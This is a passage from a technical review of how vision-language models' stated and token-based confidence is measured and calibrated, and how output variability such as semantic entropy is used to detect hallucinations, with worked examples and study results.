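If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.56 and "False" 0.14, P(true) is 0.8. This method needs token probabilities and a second query. It also assumes that the reply starts with one of the two words, which is often not the case for models that reason before they reply. Smith and Ferrie report that P(true) works poorly with these models.

The three readings can disagree because they measure different things. The token probabilities of competing words cannot add up to more than 1, so "pouch" and "bag" cannot both have 0.8. P(true) has no such limit, because the model judges each finished answer separately and may accept both. A stated number is generated text, and Ferdous suggests that small models learn a stock figure. P(true) can also be too high, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned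 text models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. None of the readings is always best. On one set of science questions in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-evaluation matched accuracy better than token confidence did for the text model Phi-2, but worse for a small Qwen model.

### Measuring the gap

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To test this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

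ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 answers with 50% confidence, of which 50 are right. The gap is 0.30 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

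ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, therefore proposed the Net Calibration Error, a signed version that drops the absolute value. Negative values mean overconfidence. The choice of bins does not affect the result, which always equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence (in the example, 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15). However, opposite errors cancel out. If 60 of 100 answers were right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 at 30%, the Net Calibration Error would be zero and the ECE 0.30.

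Groot and Valdenegro-Toro applied the measure in one of the first tests of stated confidence in VLMs. In December 2023, they asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision about 39 photographs taken in Japan, with tasks such as counting objects or naming the place. Both models were right about half the time. GPT-4V's stated confidence averaged 62.6% and Gemini's averaged 88.4%, which gives signed errors of −0.11 and −0.38. GPT-4V counted one octopus in a photograph of five, with a stated confidence of 100%. The test was very small and both models are long out of date, but later studies also found overconfidence in much larger tests.

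The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the first 100 answers in the example average 0.33. The other 100 score 0.25 each, which makes the overall score 0.29. Miscalibration accounts for 0.045 of this, which is the squared gap of 0.30 averaged over both groups. The other 0.245 would remain even if the model had stated 60% for the first group and 50% for the second, because each group mixes right and wrong answers. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so a model with a higher score does worse than one whose confidence carries no information.

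### Good calibration with bad ranking, and the reverse

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy across a group of answers. AUROC measures how consistently wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, which matters when a system uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check. The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to the same 200 answers, 110 of which are right.

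| Confidence | ECE | Signed error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers at 90% (60 right), 100 at 50% (50 right) | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| All 200 answers at 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Every right answer at 99%, every wrong answer at 95% | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0.41 | 1 |

A model that states 55% every time has perfect calibration, but its confidence scores cannot be used to identify errors. The model in the last row is badly overconfident, yet a confidence threshold of 97% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score partly rewards ranking, but it still favours the constant model in this example. A study that reports only ECE therefore gives little evidence of whether confidence can be used to catch hallucinations.

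### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of stated confidence in VLMs. They asked ten models to reason step by step, answer questions about images, videos, facts and mathematics, and state their confidence in their answers. Most models were clearly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, GPT-4.1 was 65.0% accurate, with an ECE of 0.321, while OpenAI's o3 was 73.7% accurate, with an ECE of only 0.047.

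The video results give more detail on how the two models differ. VideoMMMU contains perception questions, which ask what a video shows, and harder adaptation questions, which require applying the video's content to a new problem.

| Model | Perception: accuracy | Perception: ECE | Adaptation: accuracy | Adaptation: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.9% | 0.225 | 40.8% | 0.549 |
| o3 | 74.6% | 0.073 | 41.7% | 0.092 |

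If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4.1, the sums are 97% and 96%, so it probably stated nearly the same confidence for both kinds of question, even though its accuracy fell by 34 points. By contrast, o3 must have been less confident on the adaptation questions than on the perception questions. Mean confidence can never differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's mean confidence was at least 67% on the perception questions and at most 51% on the adaptation questions.

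Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration to training that lets a model use images in its reasoning. Only two of the ten models, o3 and o4-mini, had such training, and o4-mini was much worse calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.327 on MathVision compared with 0.111 for o3. The explanation is plausible, but both models come from OpenAI, so something else the company did could also account for the better calibration.

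The researchers also gave the models the same content as an image and as text, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as a formula. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. The text versions were easy, and a model that always states about 99% confidence looks well calibrated as long as it is almost always right, so the lower ECE may not mean that the model judges itself better when it reads text. Across all subjects, o3 was slightly better calibrated with images (ECE 0.037) than with text (0.081).

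More recent models can still be confidently wrong. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and VLMs judged whether pictures of supposed legal evidence were real or synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it stated a confidence level of 5, but only 29% of the time at level 7. For Qwen3-VL, the figure fell from 66% to 21%. On this task, a user who trusted the most confident answers would have picked the least reliable ones. But spotting fakes is an unusual task, since a good fake is designed to look convincing.

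### Token and stated confidence for the same answers

Ferdous compared two measures on the same answers from a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The model chose among four names for the dish in each of 100 food photographs, first with the original images and then with 18 damaged versions, such as blurred, compressed or darkened ones. Its mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across all versions.

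The paper highlights the result for the undamaged photographs, where the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for mean token probability. But the model got only one of those 100 questions wrong, so both figures depend on the rank of a single answer. Conditions with more errors provide better evidence, and token probability also had the higher AUROC there. With strong glare, the model made 13 errors, and the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. After heavy loss of resolution, it made eight errors, and the figures were 0.50 and 0.95.

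Token confidence also failed when the photographs became very dark. Accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, slightly below random guessing, while stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and token confidence by 0.06. The AUROC of token confidence fell to 0.62, with an interval that includes chance. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) also reports that confidence stays steady while accuracy falls as images degrade. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model, because a confidence threshold would miss most of these errors.

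Dang and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven larger models on six multiple-choice tests. On three general tests (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench), token confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than stated confidence did, for every model. On MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 for token confidence and 0.46 for stated confidence. On the harder MMMU-Pro, the order reversed for several open models, so a developer who chose a measure based on MMBench would have chosen the worse one for those models. The most extreme case was InternVL2.5-4B, with an AUROC of 0.32 for token confidence and 0.78 for stated confidence. An AUROC of 0.32 means that wrong answers usually had higher token confidence than right ones.

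### Correcting confidence after the fact

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three collections of questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, and larger size did not help. With confidence measured as the agreement among 20 sampled answers, Qwen3-VL-2B had a mean confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 56%. The 32-billion-parameter version had 95% and 65%, the same 30-point gap. Asking the models to reason first or warning them about overconfidence did not reliably help either. However, if a model is regularly too confident, a simple formula can correct its confidence scores.

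Platt scaling worked much better. It replaces each confidence c with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + d)))

and chooses a and d so that p fits a set of answers already marked right or wrong. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, the average ECE of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fell from 0.419 to 0.042. The AUROC did not change at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.710 before and after, because the formula moves every number but keeps their order (as long as a is positive).

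Changing the order required a second source of information, so Byun and colleagues added a score based on how the model's sampled answers vary for the original image and a slightly altered copy. On open-ended questions, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B. The gains were inconsistent on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions.

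A correction also depends on the images used to fit it. Ferdous fitted one to undamaged photographs, on which Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%. The correction therefore raised confidence, which lowered the ECE on most of the damaged images. On very dark photographs, however, it raised confidence from 87% to about 98% when accuracy was 22%, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

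Dang and colleagues combined token and stated confidence into one score. Their formula resembles Platt scaling but has five inputs, including both confidence readings and how closely they agree. No input has a negative weight, so a higher reading can never lower the result. A final step shifts all the scores so that their mean equals the model's accuracy. Calibration improved in most cases, but ranking often did not. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, the combined score had an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.42 for stated confidence, the better of the two readings. However, its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence, so it was worse at finding wrong answers.

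### Training a model to state better numbers

Developers can train a model to state different confidence levels instead of correcting them afterwards. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with partly damaged images. For a question about a steak, two other networks find the steak and trace its outline, and a program adds noise to that region only. The target confidence, c, falls linearly from 100% with no noise to 0% at maximum noise. The model first learns to state c, then learns in a second stage to prefer c to 100 − c. Examples with a 50% target don't contribute to the second stage because the two values are identical.

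These targets come from a formula rather than from measuring how often a model recognises the steak at each noise level, so a steak with a target of 40% might be recognisable almost every time. The training still helped somewhat, lowering the ECE of stated confidence on POPE's adversarial questions from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2. Adding noise to the whole image did not help, which suggests that tying the noise to the object in question matters. Much of the problem remained. On questions about attributes in AMBER, another hallucination test, Qwen-VL's Brier score improved from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

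### Does stated confidence depend on the reasoning?

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that a model's stated confidence barely depends on the reasoning that led to its answer, even when its calibration scores are good. The paper's main example is the training method in *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model state separate confidence levels for its visual perception and its reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after this training.

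In one test, a larger model wrote an accurate description of the image, sound reasoning and the correct answer. The researchers then introduced a single error, such as a wrong colour in the description, an arithmetic mistake or a wrong final answer, and left the rest unchanged. They measured how much more confident the tested model was in the correct version than in the flawed one. In another test, they hid the tested model's own reasoning when it rated its confidence, but left the answer visible. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks. The last two columns show differences in confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

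| Model | ECE | AUROC | Sound minus flawed | Reasoning visible minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| 4B, after training | 0.116 | 0.764 | 0.053 | −0.012 |
| 8B, before training | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| 8B, after training | 0.081 | 0.768 | 0.065 | −0.018 |

Training worked very well by the usual measures, but a planted error lowered confidence by only five to seven points, slightly less than before training. The researchers also searched the reasoning for expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and measured confidence just before each one and at the end of the sentence. Confidence moved by no more than two points in 78.5% of cases in the untrained 4B model and 49.0% in the trained version, and it did not fall systematically in either.

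Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the model's description or reasoning with an alternative, which they had requested should fit the image and lead to the same answer. They treated unchanged confidence as a failure, but with such alternatives it may have been correct. The negative values in the last column are also ambiguous, because a model that became less confident after detecting a weak step in its reasoning would produce a negative value too. For the trained 4B model, the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

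The planted errors give more convincing evidence, but they also have limits. An error in the reasoning left the correct answer in place, so confidence in that answer did not have to fall far. Some errors were also hard to spot. When asked to identify the flawed version, another VLM succeeded in only 72% to 76% of cases. Even if a quarter of the errors had no effect for that reason, an average drop in confidence of five to seven points is small for a model that is supposed to check its own work.

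### What a good calibration score still shows

A model can be well calibrated without checking its reasoning if it has learned how often it tends to be right on each kind of question. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones, and states 90% confidence for every easy question and 50% for every hard one. Its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.74, close to the averages of the trained models in the table, because most of its wrong answers are to hard questions. The AUROC is 0.5 among the easy questions alone and among the hard ones alone.

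This does not prove that the trained models work this way, but other results from Yang, Han and colleagues fit the explanation. The ten benchmarks are mostly mathematics and other reasoning tasks. On two broader tests of visual understanding, MM-Vet and GQA, the same training changed the AUROC by no more than 0.012. On both tests, the ECE improved for the 8B model but got worse for the 4B model.

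Good calibration is still useful when new questions resemble the ones in the test. A clinic that accepts 1,000 answers at 90% confidence can expect about 100 errors and plan its checks around that number. Confidence scores that are comparable across models also help a system choose between them. Smith and Ferrie had several VLMs answer each question and kept the answer with the best confidence score. Choosing answers by simple token measures often gave better results than the best single model in the group, without any correction beforehand. With other datasets, prompts or combinations of models, the same approach did worse than that model, so a developer would have to test it under the conditions in which it will be used.

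None of this shows which answers in a group are wrong. If the question about the bench is one of the 100 easy ones, the wrong answer "a pouch" gets 90%, the same as the 90 correct answers.

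## What output variability means and how it is measured

Output variability is how much the meaning of an answer, or the position of a bounding box, changes from one reply to the next. It differs from confidence, since a model could alternate between "a pouch" and "a bag" and state 95% confidence every time. Many methods look for the wrong answers within a group by asking the model again and comparing the replies.

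### Four ways to ask again

Researchers can repeat a question exactly and change only the random seed, which determines the random draws in sampling. They can also alter the image, reword the question or change the form of the task.

| What changes | What disagreement can reveal | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | The model splits its probability between several answers | Temperature and other decoding settings |
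| The image | The answer depends on fine visual detail | The change may remove evidence or alter the correct answer |
| The wording | The answer depends on how the question is put | The new question may mean something slightly different |
| The form of the task | A claim in a caption does not survive a direct question | One task may be easier, or invite the answer "yes" |

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example of answers that vary only with the random seed. A text model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRASG12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRASG12D. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way confabulations. Resampling can reveal them, but only if the temperature is high enough for less probable answers to appear.

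Slightly blurring an image tests whether an answer depends on small details. If the blur hides those details, a changed answer may be sensible. Other edits change the correct answer. For example, mirroring a photograph changes the answer to a question about which side a bag is on.

Rewording the prompt has similar problems, and it can change answers more than resampling or changing the image does. A new wording may also be closer to the training data, as was the one that sharply reduced PaliGemma's false "yes" answers in the DASH tests.

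For bounding boxes, researchers can measure the spread of the coordinates or the intersection over union (IoU) between answers instead of comparing meanings. None of these measures of disagreement shows which answer is right. The most frequent answer can be wrong, as when a model answers "pouch" seven times and "bag" twice and the correct answer is "bag".

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for text models in 2023. It measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps.

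One method of measuring output variability begins by sampling ten answers to the same question at temperature 1. It also generates one answer at temperature 0.1, which is treated as the model's actual answer and graded as right or wrong.

Next, a program groups the ten answers by meaning. It puts two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "a pouch" implies "a bag", because a pouch is a small bag, but "a bag" does not imply "a pouch", so the two go in separate groups. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

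Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups. If token probabilities are available, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If not, a discrete version simply counts the answers:

P(c) = n(c)/M

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here n(c) is the number of answers in group c, and M is the number of samples. Suppose a VLM answers the question about the bench ten times, with seven "pouch", two "bag" and one "pocket". The group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

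0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80

Semantic entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If the model answers "pouch" ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero. If semantic entropy is used as an error score, the answer is therefore classed as safe, although the photograph shows a bag.

Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement. Suppose four of the seven "pouch" answers are "a pouch", two are "it's a pouch" and one is "there is a pouch on the bench". Without grouping, the entropy would be 1.47 instead of 0.80. Ten differently worded answers that all mean "pouch" would score ln 10, or 2.30, also without grouping, which is far higher than the score for the answers that really disagree. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on 30 combinations of text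 models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so in the example it is 0.80 whether the model's actual answer is "pouch" or "bag". RadFlag, one of the scores that *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compares on medical images, depends on the actual answer. It is the share of samples whose meaning differs from that answer, which is 0.3 for "pouch" and 0.8 for "bag". RadFlag would therefore rate "bag", the right answer, as riskier because fewer samples agree with it.

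Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not meant to detect answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the model learned a common misconception from its training data.

### When grouping goes wrong

A grouping program can split answers that mean the same, which raises the entropy, or merge answers that differ, which lowers it. Suppose all ten answers name a pouch, and five add that it is brown. "A brown pouch" implies "a pouch", but not the reverse, so a program that groups answers only when each implies the other forms two groups of five, and the entropy is 0.69. If a program wrongly merged "bag" with "pouch" in the original example, the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.33.

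Both errors occur in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British television service had launched, some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The program put them in different groups and flagged the answer as a probable confabulation. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added different invented details, which pushed the entropy close to its maximum. Extracting the short answer first and grouping only that fixed the problem, but it also removed the invented details from the test, so a low score no longer reflects whether those details vary.

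Merging different outputs into one group is a serious problem with computer code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), a standard entailment model put all the sampled programs into a single group for over 80% of the Python and SQL tasks. The resulting entropy scores were close to chance at identifying faulty code. Grouping the programs by what they did, with the same entropy formula, worked better.

Short factual answers are easier to group. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits that found an accuracy of about 94%, with most errors caused by splitting long-winded refusals. Gautam and colleagues also got clearer results when they asked VLMs for short labels instead of full sentences. They compared entailment with a method that needs less computation, which turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers with similar numbers. This method often worked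 better on the short labels, while entailment did better on longer answers. But they set the similarity threshold to maximise AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong, so users without such answers may not get the same benefit.

Even perfect grouping cannot recover meanings that never appeared in the samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that discrete semantic entropy from the usual ten samples is too low on average, judged against an estimate from 100 samples. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once:

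estimated number of meanings = k × n/(n − f)

Here k is the number of meanings observed, n the number of samples and f the number of meanings that appeared once. For the bag photograph, this gives 3 × 10/9, or 3.3. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another and used the result to correct the entropy. The corrected entropy was closer to the 100-sample figure for all five text models on all four question sets.

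The formula changes nothing when all ten answers are "pouch", because no meaning appears exactly once. But a model that gives "pouch" a probability of 0.8 would produce ten identical answers about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Zero entropy from ten samples therefore does not prove that the model would never give a different answer.

### Altering the image and the question together

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, adapted semantic entropy to VLMs by changing the input before each sample. They blurred the image at five strengths and had a small language model reword the question five times, at increasing temperatures. They paired the blurred images with the rewordings in order, from mildest to strongest. The VLM answered each pair once, and a language model grouped the five answers by meaning. If the entropy across these groups exceeded 1, the method flagged the VLM's original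 answer as a hallucination. With natural logarithms, the method would flag the original answer if the five answers split two, two and one (entropy 1.05), but not if they split three, one and one (0.95).

In tests of ten VLMs on four benchmarks, VL-Uncertainty classified more answers correctly than ordinary semantic entropy in all 40 comparisons. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a difference of 21 questions. Blurring alone gave 77.1% and rewording alone 74.3%. Edits that could change the meaning of the image did worse than leaving it unaltered. For example, cropping gave 67.4%, even with the rewording.

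These results look less impressive today. The 82.1% accuracy depended heavily on the settings, which the researchers compared on the same 218 questions. A larger rewording model lowered it to 73.4%, and a slightly narrower range of blur lowered it to 74.3%. Accuracy also overstates a detector's ability when the VLM is usually right, because a detector that flags nothing is correct on every right answer. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) retested VL-Uncertainty on yes-or-no questions with three VLMs and found an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.69.

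It is also debatable whether an answer that changes with the image is a bad sign. VL-Uncertainty treats the change as evidence of a hallucination. But an answer that depends on the image ought to change when enough of the image disappears, whereas an answer based on habit may stay the same. Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), another score that Gautam and colleagues tested, builds on this second idea. It groups answers to the clean and the distorted images together, then takes the entropy of

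softmax(p(clean) + (p(clean) − p(distorted)))

where softmax exponentiates each value and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the answers to the clean photograph again split 7, 2 and 1. If the answers to distorted copies split the same way, VASE is 1.06. If they shift to four "pouch", five "bag" and one "pocket", VASE falls to 0.97. The image change thus lowers the error score, since "pouch" was more common when the photograph was clear. Gautam and colleagues found VASE the most reliable of their three scores on two sets of medical images. A report that an answer was "stable under image changes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the changes were and how the score treats them.

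### Comparing a caption with short answers

A VLM may mention a potted plant in a long caption and then answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, use this kind of contradiction to find hallucinations. They split a caption into single claims and ask the same model a yes-or-no question about each. A "no" marks the claim as a probable hallucination. The researchers expect the short answers to be more reliable because a long caption gives the model more opportunity to follow common patterns of language.

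To test this, they checked 100 short answers per model by hand. The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers that were correct.

| Type of claim | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Relation between objects | 77% | 74% |
| Attribute of an object | 80% | 82% |

The check works well for objects and less well for the rest. About one in four relations the model confirmed was still wrong, so the caption and the short answer contained the same error. The sample was also small. If the 100 answers were spread evenly over the six cells, each percentage would be based on about 17 answers.

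Han and colleagues then used the contradictions for training. The model wrote three captions for each image and learned to prefer those with fewer "no" answers. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%. This may be because the newer model contradicts itself less often and so has less to learn from, but the study does not test this.

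### Keeping several patterns instead of one score

A single entropy value hides where the disagreement occurred. Ezzati and colleagues keep this information in a detector called UHP (Unique Hallucination Pattern) Detection. A language model turns a yes-or-no question into a statement and its negation, such as "There is a hat on the bench" and "There is no hat on the bench". The VLM then labels statements as true or false in four groups:

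- the statement, with ten altered versions of the image
- the negation, with the same altered images
- four rewordings of the statement, with the original image
- four rewordings of the negation, with the original image

Suppose the VLM originally answered that there was a hat. It then labels all four rewordings of that statement true, but also labels three of the four rewordings of its negation true. All four labels in the statement group agree with the original answer, so that group's agreement is 1. Only the one "false" label in the negation group agrees with the original answer, so that group's agreement is 0.25. Testing only rewordings of the statement would show perfect consistency and miss the contradiction.

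For each group, the detector records the agreement with the original answer and the share of label pairs that match. It adds six differences between groups, which makes 14 numbers. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers go with wrong answers. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of VL-Uncertainty on two sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | AMBER: VL-Uncertainty | AMBER: UHP | PhD: VL-Uncertainty | PhD: UHP |
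|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| InternVL-4B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

UHP Detection had the highest AUROC of all the methods tested in five of the six cases. The exception was InstructBLIP on PhD, where the average entropy of the tokens reached 0.63 without any repeated questions. The full version needs 30 VLM queries per question, but a version with ten still had an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER. The best rival with ten queries had 0.76. (The paper's own comparison at equal cost mistakenly gives the rivals' scores on PhD, although its heading refers to AMBER.)

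The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled data, which semantic entropy does not. The patterns it learns also depend partly on the questions. For Qwen2.5-VL on PhD, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers trained the classifier on AMBER instead. So far, the method works only for yes-or-no questions, so it could test whether there is a hat on the bench but not whether "a pouch" is the right name for the bag.

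### Is the image unclear, or the question?

When a model's answers vary, the user may need to retake a blurred photograph or rephrase a vague question, depending on the cause. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine uncertainty scores respond to each problem. It used 600 examples from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. The image was poor in 150 examples, the question was unclear in 150, and the two did not fit together well in another 150, for example because the question could refer to several objects. The remaining 150 had none of these problems.

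The table gives the results for semantic entropy. AUROC here measures how well the score separates flawed inputs from clean ones, not wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Poor image | Unclear question | Poor fit between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

For all four models, semantic entropy detected unclear questions better than poor images. With Qwen-VL, it detected every kind of flaw well, so a user who saw a high value would know that something was wrong with the input, but not whether to retake the photograph or rephrase the question. Other scores were far less dependable. P(true), the model's assessment of its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.27 for poor images with Qwen-VL, so clean inputs usually scored as more uncertain than poor images.

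In a further test, Wang and colleagues damaged computer-generated pictures of simple shapes and counted how often a right answer became wrong. Blurring turned 64.7% of Qwen-VL's answers about attributes from right to wrong. For questions about whether an object was present, they also checked whether the uncertainty scores rose most where answers became wrong. For blur, the correlation was low in every model they compared. An uncertainty score can therefore miss the kind of image damage that causes the most errors. All four models are now old, so these figures are better evidence about the scores than about current VLMs.

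### Strong models on easy questions

Current models still vary on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, 316 of them with images. The tasks include counting mugs without steam and reading the colours of letters in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layouts or other details but keep the same underlying task. Each model answered every question six times.

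The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model gets all four questions right in four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the probability that four randomly chosen ones are all right is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers out of c. The family's score is the product of the four results. Suppose a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right. The question with the error scores 5/15, and the other three score 1, so the family scores only 0.33, although 96% of the answers were right.

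The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 86%. This is higher than independent errors would produce. A model that was right 97% of the time, independently on every try, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

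More reasoning before the answer changes this balance, as the results at low and high reasoning effort show.

| Model and effort | Right on one try | At least one of four right | All four right | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.1% |
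| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a mix of right and wrong answers to many questions. At the highest effort, it got almost every question either right every time or wrong every time. The share of questions it got wrong on all four tries stayed at 2.1%, so extra reasoning removed most of the errors that a second try might have corrected but left the persistent ones. The study graded answers only as right or wrong, so the persistent errors may still vary in content. For example, a model that counts three, five and six mugs when there are four is wrong every time, but semantic entropy would detect the disagreement.

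An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped little with these. Higher reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks, but from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based tasks.

The variants also exposed errors that repetition alone would have missed. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers in total, so a user who repeated one of those three would have seen almost no errors. Because some variants have different correct answers, the test needs an answer key as well as a comparison of the replies.

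Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the results do not show how often these models fail in everyday use. The questions are also easy only in a relative sense. People answering the original questions without tools were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the five best models on a single try. The study did not test whether people would be consistent across the variants.

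## Why a wrong answer may not vary

Asking a model the same question again often reveals errors, because a model that is wrong tends to be uncertain, and uncertainty makes its answers vary. But models can also repeat the same wrong answer, and asking again does not reveal those errors. The table shows the four possible outcomes when someone asks a question about the bag photograph ten times.

| | The ten answers agree | The ten answers vary |
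|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is right | "Dog" ten times: the system accepts a right answer | Mostly "wood", sometimes "metal": the system flags a right answer |
| The model's answer is wrong | "Pouch" ten times: the system accepts a wrong answer | "Pouch", "bag" and "pocket": the system flags a wrong answer |

If the argument were always true, the bottom left cell would be empty, but it contains self-consistent errors. In these cases all ten answers agree, so checking for disagreement cannot reveal the error.

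### Testing the two premises

Early evidence for the first premise came from image descriptions. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) measured a VLM's uncertainty about each object it mentioned as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that object. An object with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.51, and one with 0.1 scores 2.30. Hallucinated objects mostly had high scores, while objects present in the image mostly had low ones. Hallucinations were also more common near the end of a description. The paper's correction method therefore replaces uncertain or late objects with a placeholder, and a specially trained VLM then fills in a better object or removes the mention.

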